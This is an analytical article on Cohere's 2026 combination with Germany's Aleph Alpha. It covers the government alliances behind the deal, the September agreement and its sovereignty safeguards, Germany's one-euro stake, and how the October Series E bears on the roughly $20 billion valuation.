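The Canadian and German governments had been preparing closer cooperation on AI since late 2025. Their digital ministers, Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, agreed on a Canada–Germany Digital Alliance in Montréal on 8 December. They stressed the importance of "growing commercial champions" and planned to work together on large language models, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025). On 14 February 2026 they signed a joint declaration of intent on AI in Munich and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a platform for cooperation with other trusted countries. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists computing infrastructure, research and training as its main subjects.

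Neither announcement mentions Cohere or Aleph Alpha or contains an order for AI services. But the two companies were already negotiating by the February declaration, if Handelsblatt's dates are right. Handelsblatt also reported that the German digital ministry had argued for the merger, and that the government wanted development work done in Germany and data centres under European law, with no access for other countries.

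Germany's reported plan to become an anchor customer would be the most valuable promise for Cohere. An anchor customer is a large early buyer whose orders provide steady income and reassure other customers. The Decoder adds that Berlin wanted to give sovereign AI priority in public purchasing. The Next Web considers the anchor role the deal's most significant structural feature, but the joint release doesn't mention it. The table separates existing agreements from intentions as of April 2026.

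| Commitment | Status |
|---|---|
| Canadian funding of up to C$240 million for Cohere's C$725 million computing project | Final since March 2025 |
| Cohere's contract with Canada's innovation department | Existing contract |
| Aleph Alpha's work for Germany's digital ministry and Baden-Württemberg | Existing contracts |
| Digital Alliance and Sovereign Technology Alliance | Political cooperation, no orders |
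| Germany as anchor customer | Reported intention, no amount |
| Priority for sovereign AI in German purchasing | Reported intention |
| Schwarz Group's €500 million | Stated intention, form undisclosed |
| Joint offering on STACKIT | Plan, no published contract |

The Government of Canada (2025) announced the Canadian computing money a year before the merger plan, and Hemmadi reported the contract with the innovation department. Each existing government agreement in the table was with either Cohere or Aleph Alpha. Canada later also promised to invest in the Series E. In Germany, a minister can't simply assign future orders to a favoured supplier, because public bodies in the EU generally have to put large contracts out to tender.

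German orders would also have to be far larger than before to affect the price much. A contract equal to Aleph Alpha's entire 2025 revenue would bring in about $48 million a year, a fifth of Cohere's ARR at the end of 2025.

### The case for the deal

Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told Hemmadi that Cohere needs engineers in each new market to adapt its software to customers, and that adding Aleph Alpha's team was much faster than building one. But Cohere already had technical staff in Germany, and in Korea and Japan it works through partnerships with LG CNS and Fujitsu. Hiring alone can't explain the price either, because $2 billion for about 250 people is about $8 million each. Her argument about speed is stronger for Aleph Alpha's government contracts and customer relationships, which a foreign company would need years to build. Pineau thought it was too early to say whether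 Cohere would keep any of Aleph Alpha's technology.

Solomon, the minister, told Hemmadi that governments and businesses now have to choose "either a hyperscaler or hegemon", meaning the American cloud giants or China, and that the merger would make Cohere large enough to be a viable alternative. The revenue figures don't support this. Cohere's ARR and Aleph Alpha's revenue add up to less than $300 million, while The Next Web put the ARR of the American company Anthropic at $30 billion in April, about a hundred times as much. Aleph Alpha's contribution barely changes that ratio. A supplier of sovereign AI can survive at a much smaller size if some customers refuse to buy from American companies, but its success then depends on that refusal rather than on its size.

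Patrick Pichette, a partner at Inovia Capital, hopes for "a non-U.S., non-China infrastructure for the world". Inovia co-led Cohere's 2025 round, so he gains from a high valuation. But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose January analysis Goldman summarises, points out that other countries depend for their computing power on supply chains that the US and China largely control. Hosting on STACKIT can reduce dependence on American cloud operators, but Cohere would still need chips, and the American chipmaker Nvidia is one of its shareholders.

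### The case against it

The newsletter hightechinvesting argues that Cohere was simply buying Aleph Alpha to expand into Europe, and that words such as "merger" and "alliance" wrongly suggest a partnership of equals. The German government encouraged the deal, but Aleph Alpha still had enough cash for more than two years and didn't need a state-backed rescue in April. It would be fairer to call the deal a rescue if Germany later paid the combined company more than a competitor would charge, because public money would then be supporting the price that Aleph Alpha's shareholders received.

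A more serious objection is that control of a German company is moving abroad. The Decoder argues that a Canadian purchase of Germany's best-known AI company exposes Europe's dependence on foreign AI, and blames governments for responding years too late. Schwarz Group's earlier statements support the objection. In the January announcement, three months before the group backed Aleph Alpha's sale to a Toronto company, Müller praised Aleph Alpha by saying, "As a German company, it is subject to German law – without compromise."

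Wildberger replied in Berlin that "Canada is more than a partner, Canada is a friend", and joked that the new company had German-Canadian citizenship. Gomez promised that Aleph Alpha's workforce would grow. A more substantial reply is that customers can keep control of their data whoever owns the supplier, if the software runs on machines in Germany and their contracts guarantee that it will keep working. This matters most to ministries that use AI to process confidential files.

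It only partly answers the objection, because the owners still decide which models to develop, where the researchers work and whether to sell the company again. Schwarz Group had vetoes at Aleph Alpha, but it would hold only a small stake in Cohere and would lose that power unless it negotiated new rights. heise notes that the Canadians would clearly be in charge and that Europe had no standard rules for deciding whether such a company counts as sovereign. The EU was planning a Cloud and AI Development Act that could set criteria for suppliers to public administrations. If those criteria included European ownership, Cohere could lose access to some of the government business that made Aleph Alpha worth buying.

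## The agreement signed in September 2026: name, headquarters, leadership and safeguards

Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed their definitive agreement on 16 September 2026, almost five months after announcing the plan. They disclosed the combined company's name, its planned sites, an approximate number of employees and two new executives, but no price, so the signing adds no evidence for the $20 billion valuation. Cohere also promised "unique governance safeguards" without explaining them. These are probably rights for the German government, which confirmed in November that it intends to take a one-euro stake in Cohere.

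### From plan to contract

By early July the talks were taking longer than some participants had hoped. Handelsblatt reported the delay, citing people in the companies and in government, and Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht: Aleph-Alpha-Fusion mit Cohere verzögert sich* (2026) summarises its report. The two sides had not yet agreed on how many of Aleph Alpha's employees Cohere would take on, who would lead the company, or what protective rights the German government would get. Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Schwarz Digits said jointly that they were still working towards a deal and remained determined to combine.

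Handelsblatt did not report the price or the 90/10 ownership split as sticking points. This suggests that the April split still stood, since the newspaper would probably have heard about a dispute over money too. The evidence is weak, though, because Handelsblatt gave the open points only as examples.

According to the same report, Cohere may have mainly wanted Schwarz Group's promised investment and the chance to win the German state as an anchor customer. If so, the government was well placed to insist on rights of its own. Aleph Alpha could also wait, because it had enough cash for more than two years.

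Cohere registered in the Lobbyregister on 5 December 2025 to prepare for dealing with German politicians. This was three days before the Canadian and German digital ministers agreed on their Digital Alliance and about a month before talks with Aleph Alpha reportedly began. Cohere declared no spending on lobbying for 2025, which is plausible because it registered in December.

On 25 August Aidan Gomez gave a talk on AI and the economy at a retreat of the German cabinet. He told Tagesspiegel Background, a specialist news service, that the two sides had made great progress and were very close to a conclusion, but would not discuss details. Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht: Aleph-Alpha-Fusion mit Cohere kurz vor Abschluss* (2026) summarises the interview in words that could also mean closing, when the deal takes legal effect, but only the signing followed three weeks later. The government that invited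 him was promoting the merger and considering becoming a customer while its own protective rights were still under negotiation, or had been a few weeks earlier.

Gomez announced the signing at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal, and called the combined company "a Canadian-German champion". Aleph Alpha co-founder Samuel Weinbach joined him on stage, as he had in Berlin in April. Weinbach said yes when asked whether the company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI giants* (2026).

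### What kind of contract it is

On its website, Cohere called the contract a "definitive business combination agreement". "Business combination" can mean any transaction that brings two businesses under common control, so the term could describe either a merger or a purchase.

German law makes a purchase more likely than a direct merger. It provides for direct cross-border mergers only with companies from the European Economic Area, so Aleph Alpha can't merge directly into Cohere, which is based in Toronto. The easiest route is for Cohere to buy all of Aleph Alpha's shares with its own. Aleph Alpha would then continue as a German subsidiary, even if customers no longer saw its name. Cohere has not confirmed this structure, but it fits the share exchange that newspapers reported in April.

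Aleph Alpha's shareholders had probably approved the deal by September. In April the plan still needed their approval, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian AI firm Cohere to merge with German company Aleph Alpha* (2026), but in Cohere's September statement the deal is subject only to final regulatory approvals. Because the owners are the sellers in a share purchase, Jonas Andrulis, who held 28% in January, would normally have had to agree to sell his stake, unless a drag-along clause allowed a majority of the owners to force the rest to sell on the same terms. Such clauses are common in start-ups, but neither company has disclosed whether Aleph Alpha had one.

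### The Cohere name

The combined company will operate worldwide as Cohere, as the two sides had planned in April. Deutscher reports that the change takes effect once regulators clear the deal. Until then the companies remain separate, and Aleph Alpha continues to release products under its own name. In early October it published the language model Kolibri for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha: 'Souveräne KI made in Germany'* (2026).

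In giving up its name, Aleph Alpha loses a German brand that was useful for selling to German ministries, and Cohere will have to persuade the same customers with a Canadian one. Keeping both brands would have cost more and made the deal look less like a union of equals, although dropping the smaller company's name also makes it look less equal. It is still unclear whether product names such as PhariaAI will be kept.

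### Toronto, Berlin and Heidelberg

In April, Cohere promised a second headquarters in Germany. In September it named Berlin, but only as part of its "plans for the company to be dual-headquartered". BetaKit and Deutscher both reported the two headquarters as settled, which is slightly stronger than Cohere's wording.

The German headquarters moves from Heidelberg to Berlin, and Heidelberg becomes a research centre. BetaKit already calls Aleph Alpha "Berlin-based", but Cohere's (2026) press release for the signing is datelined Toronto and Heidelberg. The move makes commercial sense because the federal ministries in Berlin are the customers Cohere most wants. It is less welcome for Baden-Württemberg, which includes Heidelberg and was an early user of Aleph Alpha's software.

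The research in Heidelberg has some obvious uses for Cohere. Deutscher describes a software library from Aleph Alpha that can double the speed of language models, and a method for preventing false statements when a model answers from retrieved documents. Cohere's Embed and Rerank models find the documents for such systems, so the method fits its business particularly well.

Cohere may not employ everyone who does this research, even if it runs a research centre in Heidelberg. If Aleph Alpha Research still belongs to a foundation, Cohere is buying the licence to its results and not the organisation.

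### Which country's law applies

A company's headquarters is where its managers work. A company can have two, and its management can usually move or close one without changing the company's legal form. The legal seat is the official home set in the company's founding documents, and it normally determines which company law applies. That law governs how shareholders elect directors, what duties directors have, and how minority shareholders can protect themselves.

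Canada's federal company law requires at least a quarter of a company's directors to be resident Canadians, while Ontario, where Toronto is, no longer has such a rule. In Germany, a GmbH with more than 500 employees must give a third of its supervisory board seats to employee representatives.

The parent's legal seat is not clear from public documents. The Lobbyregister lists "Cohere Inc." at 171 John Street in Toronto, but this is a contact address. Companies formed under Canadian federal law, Ontario law or the law of an American state such as Delaware can all use the ending "Inc." Canadian law is the most likely because Cohere was founded in Canada, but start-ups with American investors often choose Delaware.

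A headquarters in Berlin would not put the parent under German company law. German law would still govern Aleph Alpha if it remains a GmbH, but that would give it little independence. The owners of a GmbH can issue binding instructions to its managers, and Cohere would be the only owner after closing. The German headquarters therefore depends entirely on contracts for its protection. In October, Canada protected its own interests by attaching a condition about the headquarters to its investment.

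### More than 1,000 employees

Cohere expects the deal to increase its headcount to more than 1,000 people in Europe and North America. In April, Aleph Alpha had about 250 employees and Cohere had 500 or more, which suggested a lower total. If Aleph Alpha's headcount hasn't changed, Cohere alone must have more than 750 people.

It is therefore hard to tell from the total what will happen to Aleph Alpha's staff, which was one of the unresolved questions in July. Cohere could pass 1,000 employees with all 250 of them or with only 100. In April Gomez promised that Aleph Alpha's workforce would grow, but the September announcement gives no separate number for Germany.

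It is a little odd that the two sides had to negotiate over this, because employees keep the same employer and contracts when a buyer acquires a company's shares. If the buyer acquires only part of a business, German law automatically transfers the employees of that part. The dispute was probably about how many jobs Cohere would keep afterwards, and for how long. Cohere may instead have wanted only some of Aleph Alpha's activities, so the sellers had to find a place for the rest.

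### The new executives

Gomez remains chief executive. Cohere announced two appointments, both of which take effect at closing.

Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives, becomes chief operating officer of the merged company. Cohere defines the job as leading its "global operating model and organizational scaling", which should include combining the two workforces. Scheer has a background in consulting, and founded the data analytics company fable+ before joining Accenture, which bought it. The choice suits a company that has to absorb a competitor and grow quickly, though Scheer has helped lead Aleph Alpha only since January.

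Weinbach, who shared the post of chief research officer at Aleph Alpha, becomes Cohere's chief research officer. Cohere already has a chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta before joining in 2025. Pineau's job covers AI strategy across research, products and policy, so it overlaps with Weinbach's. Weinbach would most naturally run the research teams and report to Pineau, but Cohere has not published the reporting lines. They will matter when the company decides which models to keep, because Weinbach helped create Aleph Alpha's technology and Pineau was not ready in April to commit to any of it.

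Reto Spörri, Aleph Alpha's other chief executive, is not one of the two appointees. Neither company has announced a new post for Spörri, who could easily return to Schwarz Group, given their ties, or stay on to manage the German subsidiary.

Two senior jobs are a good result for a company whose owners reportedly get a tenth of the shares. They lend some support to Forrester analyst Thomas Hutton's view that the two sides would share power. But both posts rank below the chief executive, and a chief executive or board can replace whoever holds them. Lasting influence would have to come from the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive.

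Cohere did not announce any board seats with the two appointments. Schwarz Group's existing seat on Aleph Alpha's supervisory board would lose most of its value once Cohere owned the company. As lead investor in the Series E, the group could ask for a seat on Cohere's board instead, as lead investors often do. Germany's federal government may also want a seat, because German budget law generally allows it to buy into a private company only if it gets adequate influence, particularly on the supervisory board or a similar body.

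### The governance safeguards

The only official wording on the safeguards at the signing is in the subtitle of the release, where Cohere promises "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" and commits to investing in Canada and Germany. Cohere doesn't specify there who holds the safeguards or what they can prevent. In April, chief financial officer François Chadwick was similarly general when he told Mukherjee and Ersen that Cohere would "maintain the sovereignty requirements that are being addressed in Europe".

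Germany's digital ministry gave a clearer account on 26 November, when it confirmed a report in the magazine Der Spiegel. Knauth (2026) reports in *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* that the federal government wants to acquire a stake in Cohere for a symbolic euro, and that the finance ministry has approved it. Despite its size, the stake comes with far-reaching special rights, which a digital ministry spokesperson described as concrete "governance guarantees" that secure the goal of digital sovereignty.

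This wording is so close to that of the September release that both probably refer to the same arrangement. It also matches the protective rights for the German government that were still unsettled in July. The government therefore probably holds the safeguards, although neither Cohere nor the ministry has published the text.

The arrangement resembles a golden share, a tiny stake that gives a government powers an ordinary shareholder of that size would not have. At a valuation of $20 billion, one euro buys less than a ten-billionth of the company, so the stake's value lies entirely in the rights attached to it.

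According to the ministry, Cohere has agreed to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and development, and investment there. These duties differ from a veto, which would let the government stop a decision before Cohere carried it out. The ministry mentions guarantees and Knauth mentions special rights, which suggests that the government also has some vetoes, but neither identifies a decision it could block.

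Such rights can be specific. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a golden share that lets the president veto moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, changing the company's name, transferring jobs or production abroad and cutting promised investment. A similar list for Cohere would probably cover the Berlin headquarters, the Heidelberg research centre and a sale of the company to an American buyer. It could also cover moving Aleph Alpha's models or customer contracts out of Germany.

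The legal force of the safeguards depends on where the parties wrote them down. A right in the company's founding documents normally binds every later shareholder and can be hard to remove. A contractual right binds only those who signed the contract, and the government might have to go to court to enforce it, while a promise in a press release binds hardly anyone. The ministry said that Cohere commits itself, which suggests a contract or something stronger. Even then, a duty to "contribute" to German competitiveness is too vague to enforce, and a promise to secure jobs needs to specify how many jobs and until when.

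The government's influence also depends on which company it will part-own. Knauth's report puts the stake in Cohere, and a right in the parent company could cover a sale of the whole group. But one euro is the smallest possible share in a GmbH, so the stake could instead be in the German subsidiary. The government could then protect Aleph Alpha's staff, technology and contracts, but it would have no say in a sale of Cohere itself.

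EU law might limit the government's rights too. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against parts of a German law that gave the state of Lower Saxony special influence over Volkswagen, because those provisions could deter investors from other countries. The risk is smaller for the Cohere stake, because rights that a government negotiates with a willing company are easier to defend than rights it creates by statute.

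Strong safeguards would partly answer the objection that control of a German company is moving abroad. The government would hold its rights in order to protect German interests, whereas Schwarz Group's old vetoes protected those interests only as long as doing so suited Schwarz Group. The safeguards would not give Germany control over what Cohere builds or whom it serves. They would also disadvantage the other shareholders, because a company that needs a government's permission to sell itself has fewer potential buyers. Those shareholders may gladly accept this if the safeguards make German ministries more willing to place orders.

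The digital ministry said it was examining a larger stake, without giving an amount. Unlike the one-euro stake, a larger investment would put public money at risk at a valuation that private investors had set.

### What remains undisclosed

The companies disclosed no new price at the signing, so the $20 billion valuation and the 90/10 split still come from the April press reports. The companies could have changed either number over the summer without making it public.

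Because the contract is unpublished, several other terms that affect its value are missing too:

| Undisclosed term | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of Cohere shares issued | It would confirm or refute the 90/10 split |
| Effect of the Series E on the split | New shares could reduce Aleph Alpha's tenth |
| Order in which Aleph Alpha's owners get paid | Investors may receive more than their percentage, and Andrulis less |
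| Limits on reselling the new shares | Shares that owners can't sell are worth less to them |
| Deadline and break-up fee | They determine what happens if the deal fails |
| Job guarantees in Germany | They limit how far Cohere can cut costs |
| The government's special rights | They could restrict a later sale |

Whether Aleph Alpha's stake is set before or after the Series E could change its value by hundreds of millions of dollars. A week before the signing, the Globe and Mail reported that Cohere was close to raising between $2 billion and $3 billion, so both sides knew that many new shares were coming. If the combined company is worth $20 billion before the round and raises $3 billion, a 10% stake set before the round would shrink to 8.7% (10% × 20/23), worth $2 billion. If Aleph Alpha's owners are instead guaranteed 10% after the round, their stake would be worth $2.3 billion, and the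 extra $300 million would come from Cohere's existing shareholders.

The contract could fix either the number of shares Aleph Alpha's owners receive or the value of those shares. With a fixed number, the owners gain or lose along with the other shareholders. If investors valued the combined company at only $15 billion, the owners' 10% stake would be worth $1.5 billion. With a fixed value of $2 billion, they would instead receive 13.3% of the company at that valuation. The reported 90/10 split suggests a fixed number, which is also simpler when the buyer's shares have no daily market price.

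## The October 2026 funding round and what it says about the price

On 29 October 2026 Cohere announced its Series E at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, about $25.5 billion. That includes up to $5 billion of new money, not all of which Cohere had raised. Without the new money the valuation is $20.5 billion, almost the same as the $20 billion that newspapers reported in April. At that price Aleph Alpha's one-tenth stake is worth between $2 billion and $2.3 billion, and it would shrink to about 8% of the company if Cohere raised the full amount. The price is easier to defend than it was in April because Cohere's revenue has grown since then. The round is an imperfect market test, since most of the investors want something from Cohere besides a return on their shares.

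### The terms

Cohere (2026) announced an "initial close" and a target of C$7 billion. In a round with several closes, a first group of investors signs, and the company then keeps selling shares to others, usually on the same terms. Cohere did not disclose the size of the first close. *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere's record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026) reports that chief financial officer François Chadwick told Bloomberg the first close includes "most of it". If "it" means the full target, investors had committed more than half, or over C$3.5 billion ($2.5 billion).

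Schwarz Group companies led the round. The other new investors are the Canadian government, the technology investor Bullhound Capital and Bell Ventures, the investment arm of the telecoms company Bell. Three existing shareholders also took part: Nvidia, Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Cohere plans to spend the money on new models, products for specific industries, expansion abroad and long-term computing capacity for training.

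Bloomberg's valuation of $20.5 billion and Cohere's of C$35.7 billion look like rival figures, but they agree. Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, converts C$1.6 billion to $1.14 billion, which is about C$1.40 to the US dollar. Bloomberg's figure leaves out the new money, which it puts at up to $5 billion:

$20.5 billion + $5 billion = $25.5 billion ≈ C$35.8 billion

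The pre-money valuation is $20.5 billion, and the post-money valuation is C$35.7 billion if Cohere sells every share it hopes to sell. If the round stopped at $2.5 billion, the post-money valuation would be $23 billion. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) puts the valuation at $36 billion without qualification, but that figure is in Canadian dollars and includes money Cohere may never raise. The pre-money figure is the right one to compare with April's valuation.

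In September, The Globe and Mail reported a raise of $2 billion to $3 billion at a $20 billion valuation, according to McLauchlan (2026) in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*. Seven weeks later the target was up to $5 billion, and the price had not fallen. If the September valuation was post-money, the pre-money price rose from $17–18 billion to $20.5 billion.

### Does the $20.5 billion include Aleph Alpha?

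Coverage of the October round doesn't make clear whether the $20.5 billion valuation is for the combined company, but some earlier reports suggest that it is. In April, SiliconANGLE described a funding round "into the combined company", and *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) used nearly the same words in September. The Financial Times had also applied its $20 billion figure to the combined company, and $20.5 billion is so close that it is probably the same valuation, slightly updated.

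On the other hand, Cohere did not yet own Aleph Alpha when it announced the first close. McLauchlan said that day that the purchase was in its final steps. Bloomberg also wrote that the price roughly tripled Cohere's value from a year earlier, which is a like-for-like comparison only if the price excludes Aleph Alpha. But reporters often make such comparisons without adjusting for an acquisition, so this is weak evidence.

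Suppose Cohere has 90 million shares and has promised 10 million more to Aleph Alpha's owners (the numbers are invented, but the ratio is the reported one). If the $20.5 billion covers all 100 million, a share costs $205. If it covers only the 90 million, a share costs $228, and the buyer is betting that Aleph Alpha will be worth $2.3 billion when the other 10 million shares are issued. An investor with doubts about Aleph Alpha would insist on the lower price. The two companies had signed their agreement six weeks before, so everyone in the round knew about the promised shares, and investors routinely count promised shares, such as staff options, in a pre-money valuation. The $20.5 billion is therefore somewhat more likely to include the promised shares than to exclude them.

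Whether the $20.5 billion valuation includes Aleph Alpha makes little difference to the value of its owners' 10% stake. If it does, the stake is worth $2.05 billion. If the valuation covers only Cohere, which makes up 90% of the combined company, the whole is worth $22.8 billion and the stake about $2.3 billion.

### Who owns what after a full round

| | Aleph Alpha included | Cohere alone |
|---|---|---|
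| Both companies before the new money | $20.5 billion | $22.8 billion |
| Both companies after $5 billion of new money | $25.5 billion | $27.8 billion |
| Series E investors | 19.6% | 18.0% |
| Cohere's earlier shareholders | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| Aleph Alpha's shareholders | 8.0% | 8.2% |

In the first column, the new investors' share is 5 divided by 25.5. The other two groups split the remaining 80.4% nine to one. Nvidia, Inovia and Prosperity7 belong to two groups because they already owned shares and bought more.

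The percentages assume that the signed contract kept the April split, that the split applies before the round, that all $5 billion buys new shares at one price, and that Cohere has issued no shares for other purposes. If the contract instead guarantees Aleph Alpha's owners 10% after the round, their stake is worth $2.55 billion in the first case, and the extra $500 million comes from Cohere's earlier shareholders. Cohere may also have paid partly in shares for Aisle, a Czech cybersecurity start-up that McLauchlan reports it bought in October. A smaller round would leave existing shareholders with a higher percentage of a smaller total. With $2.5 billion of new money, Aleph Alpha's owners would have 8.9%, still worth $2.05 billion.

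Those dollar values treat all shares as equal, which they may not be. Investors in late funding rounds usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose only the Series E investors have that right, and somebody later buys the whole company for $10 billion. The Series E investors would take back their $5 billion, since their 19.6% stake would bring them only $1.96 billion. Aleph Alpha's owners would get a tenth of the remaining $5 billion, or $500 million, instead of the $800 million they would get from 8% of the full price. Neither company has disclosed what kind of shares Aleph Alpha's owners will receive.

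Schwarz Group's total stake is less certain. Its fifth of Aleph Alpha would become 1.6% of Cohere after a full round. If its whole $600 million commitment buys shares, that adds 2.4%, for a total of 4%. But the commitment is "structured financing", and if only a quarter of it buys shares, as in Aleph Alpha's 2023 round, the total is just over 2%. The stake could also be larger, because the group may have added money since April. Lead investors often contribute the most, yet Schwarz Group, which leads this round, has a known commitment of only about half the Canadian government's maximum of $1.14 billion. At that maximum, the government would own 4.5% of Cohere, more than Schwarz Group would on the known figures.

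### Revenue caught up with the price

Dina reports that Cohere's ARR grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, to at least 2.65 times its earlier level. Investors had valued Cohere at $7 billion at the start of that period. If the $20.5 billion valuation includes Aleph Alpha, Cohere's 90% share is worth $18.45 billion, or 2.64 times as much, so investors were paying about the same for each dollar of Cohere's recurring revenue as they had a year earlier. If the $20.5 billion is for Cohere alone, they were paying about 10% more.

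This comparison does not depend on the size of Cohere's ARR, but estimating that ARR in dollars requires a starting level. If ARR was about $170 million in September 2025, as steady growth through that year implies, it was about $450 million a year later. Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* suggests slightly lower ARR through 2025, and if the September level was $150 million, ARR was about $400 million a year later. Cohere's $18.45 billion valuation is then 41 to 46 times its ARR. That is still very expensive, but much less so than the multiple of 75 implied by the April price and the latest ARR figure available at the time.

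The same numbers show that growth has slowed. Going from $240 million in December to $400–450 million in September requires growth of 18 to 24% a quarter, compared with about 40% a quarter in 2025. The starting estimate makes little difference to this finding. At 40% a quarter, ARR would have passed $650 million by the end of September, and Cohere could have announced a growth rate closer to 300%.

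If growth was even over the first three quarters of 2026, ARR at the end of March was just under $300 million, rather than the $340 million that continued 40% growth would have produced. At the multiple investors had paid in September 2025, that made Cohere worth about $12 billion. The April reports implied $18 billion, about 50% more, and revenue did not catch up with that price until the autumn. If the price really dates from the spring, the October investors paid almost nothing for six months of growth.

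An unchanged multiple is still generous for a company whose growth has slowed, because investors pay mostly for future revenue. At 20% growth a quarter, Cohere would need about two years to reach $1.8 billion of ARR, which would bring its $18 billion valuation down to ten times revenue. In 2025, the wait for a multiple of ten looked much shorter.

Cohere also reports that its customer count rose twentyfold in a year, to 300. If that is right, it had about 15 customers in the autumn of 2025, paying an average of some $10 million a year each, and the average has since dropped below $1.5 million. Either most of the new customers are small or Cohere has changed what it counts as a customer. Most of the money probably still comes from the large accounts, which include the Canadian banks RBC and TD, the accounting firm PwC and the German submarine maker TKMS.

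### Mistral's price a few weeks earlier

Cohere's French rival Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a post-money valuation of €21 billion, according to Riehl. Its pre-money valuation was therefore €18 billion, or about $20 billion at late-October exchange rates. Investors gave the two companies nearly the same pre-money valuation within two months of each other.

Newspapers had reported Cohere's $20 billion valuation by April, so Mistral's later round can't have been the model for it. That round may have made the price easier to defend in October, when a new investor could see that others had just valued Cohere's nearest rival at about the same amount. Mistral's valuation had risen by less than half from $14 billion a year before, while Cohere's rose to more than two and a half times its earlier level.

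Two similar valuations support each other only if they rest on different assumptions. These two could both rest on the belief that governments and large companies will pay for AI they can control themselves. If that demand falls short of expectations, both valuations are too high. Comparing each company's ratio of valuation to revenue would be more useful than comparing the valuations alone.

Trinh reports that Gomez told the audience at the October announcement, "we now have the largest AI company outside the United States and China". Whether that is true by valuation depends on how much of the round is complete. Mistral is valued at €21 billion, or about C$32.7 billion. Cohere is valued at C$28.7 billion before the new money, so it has to raise C$4 billion to match Mistral. Chadwick's description of the completed share as "most of it" guarantees only C$3.5 billion. Adding a separately valued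 Aleph Alpha would put Cohere ahead, but that purchase had not closed.

### Investors with other reasons to pay

Most investors in the round, including Schwarz Group, have some other interest in Cohere, which makes the price weaker evidence.

| Investor | Other interest in Cohere |
|---|---|
| Schwarz Group | Part-owner of Aleph Alpha, wants to host Cohere's models on its cloud |
| Government of Canada | Customer, funder of Cohere's computing, regulator |
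| Nvidia | Sells the chips on which companies train and run AI models |
| Bell Ventures | Its parent company is a customer |
| Prosperity7 Ventures | Its owner sponsors the Aston Martin racing team, a customer |
| Inovia Capital | Already a shareholder |
| Bullhound Capital | None known |

A racing team's software contract is very unlikely to have persuaded Aramco's fund to invest. Nvidia's link to Cohere matters more, because Cohere will spend a good part of the new money on computing, and some of that spending will come back to Nvidia as sales. Nvidia can therefore justify paying more for the shares than a pension fund could.

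Still, the round raised money from beyond the two strategic investors whose contributions are known. If the first close exceeded $2.5 billion and included all of the Canadian government's $1.14 billion and Schwarz Group's $600 million, the other investors committed at least $760 million. That is more than the $600 million Cohere raised in all of its 2025 round, at nearly three times the price. Bullhound's contribution would be the most informative figure, because the firm did not already own shares and was not seeking a contract, but Cohere has not published the amount.

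The Canadian government described its purchase as "a commercial investment", made alongside private investors. But François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, called such stakes "strategic" and Cohere the "poster child" for them, according to Riehl (2026), in *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, presented these stakes as part of a plan to keep AI companies from leaving the country. Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, mentions the chip companies Taalas and Tenstorrent as the kind of loss Solomon wants to prevent.

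The government's motives needn't be bad, but they mean that the price it pays may exceed what the shares are worth. Suppose Canada would have spent a fifth of the money on the jobs and the headquarters alone (again an invented number). Then the shares need to be worth only 80 cents for every dollar it pays, which corresponds to a post-money valuation of $20.4 billion instead of $25.5 billion, or $15.4 billion before the new money.

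The federal government was also in a poor position to bargain. Scott (2026), in *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, recalls that a year before the round the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, had declared, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion." After that promise, the government couldn't easily walk away over the price. It also had an indirect interest in Cohere already, because its Business Development Bank had bought shares in 2025. A higher price in the new round would raise the paper value of those shares.

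The Series E is better evidence of the price than the April reports, which rested on one strategic investor's planned commitment. In the Series E, several investors accepted a valuation of about $20 billion when they had to commit cash. The round does not show that a buyer interested only in the return would have paid as much for the entire company, which nobody was asked to do.

### What Canada gets for its money

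Canada's commitment is for up to C$1.6 billion. Scott calls it probably the largest equity investment the federal government has ever made in a single private technology company, three times the size of the fund it had planned for stakes in smaller firms. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere promised in return:

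- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- at least C$1.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) for additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- continued Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters
- research partnerships in Canada, with openings for students and recent graduates
- continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The computing promise is the most expensive. It is slightly more than everything the government will pay, about a quarter of a full Series E and nearly three years of Cohere's current ARR. Trinh gives a larger plan to spend C$4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, which presumably includes this promise. Cohere might have spent much of this money anyway, since it needs computing to train its models, but the condition adds a requirement about location. Because the wording is "commit", long leases in someone else's data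 centre might count, as well as buildings and chips that Cohere owns.

The jobs would roughly double the combined workforce of Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which is just over 1,000 people. The investment works out to C$1.6 million per job, but the government also gets shares that it may one day sell at a profit.

Canada will pay in stages, and Cohere has to report regularly on its progress. This makes the promises easier to enforce, because the government could presumably withhold a later payment if Cohere fell behind. Paying in stages also makes the investment harder to value. If Canada buys every instalment of shares at the October price, it gains if Cohere's value has risen by then and overpays if it has fallen. If each instalment is priced at Cohere's current valuation, the 4.5% is only a rough guide. Venture investors who spoke to Scott still wanted to know which milestones Cohere must reach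 and what control the government gets.

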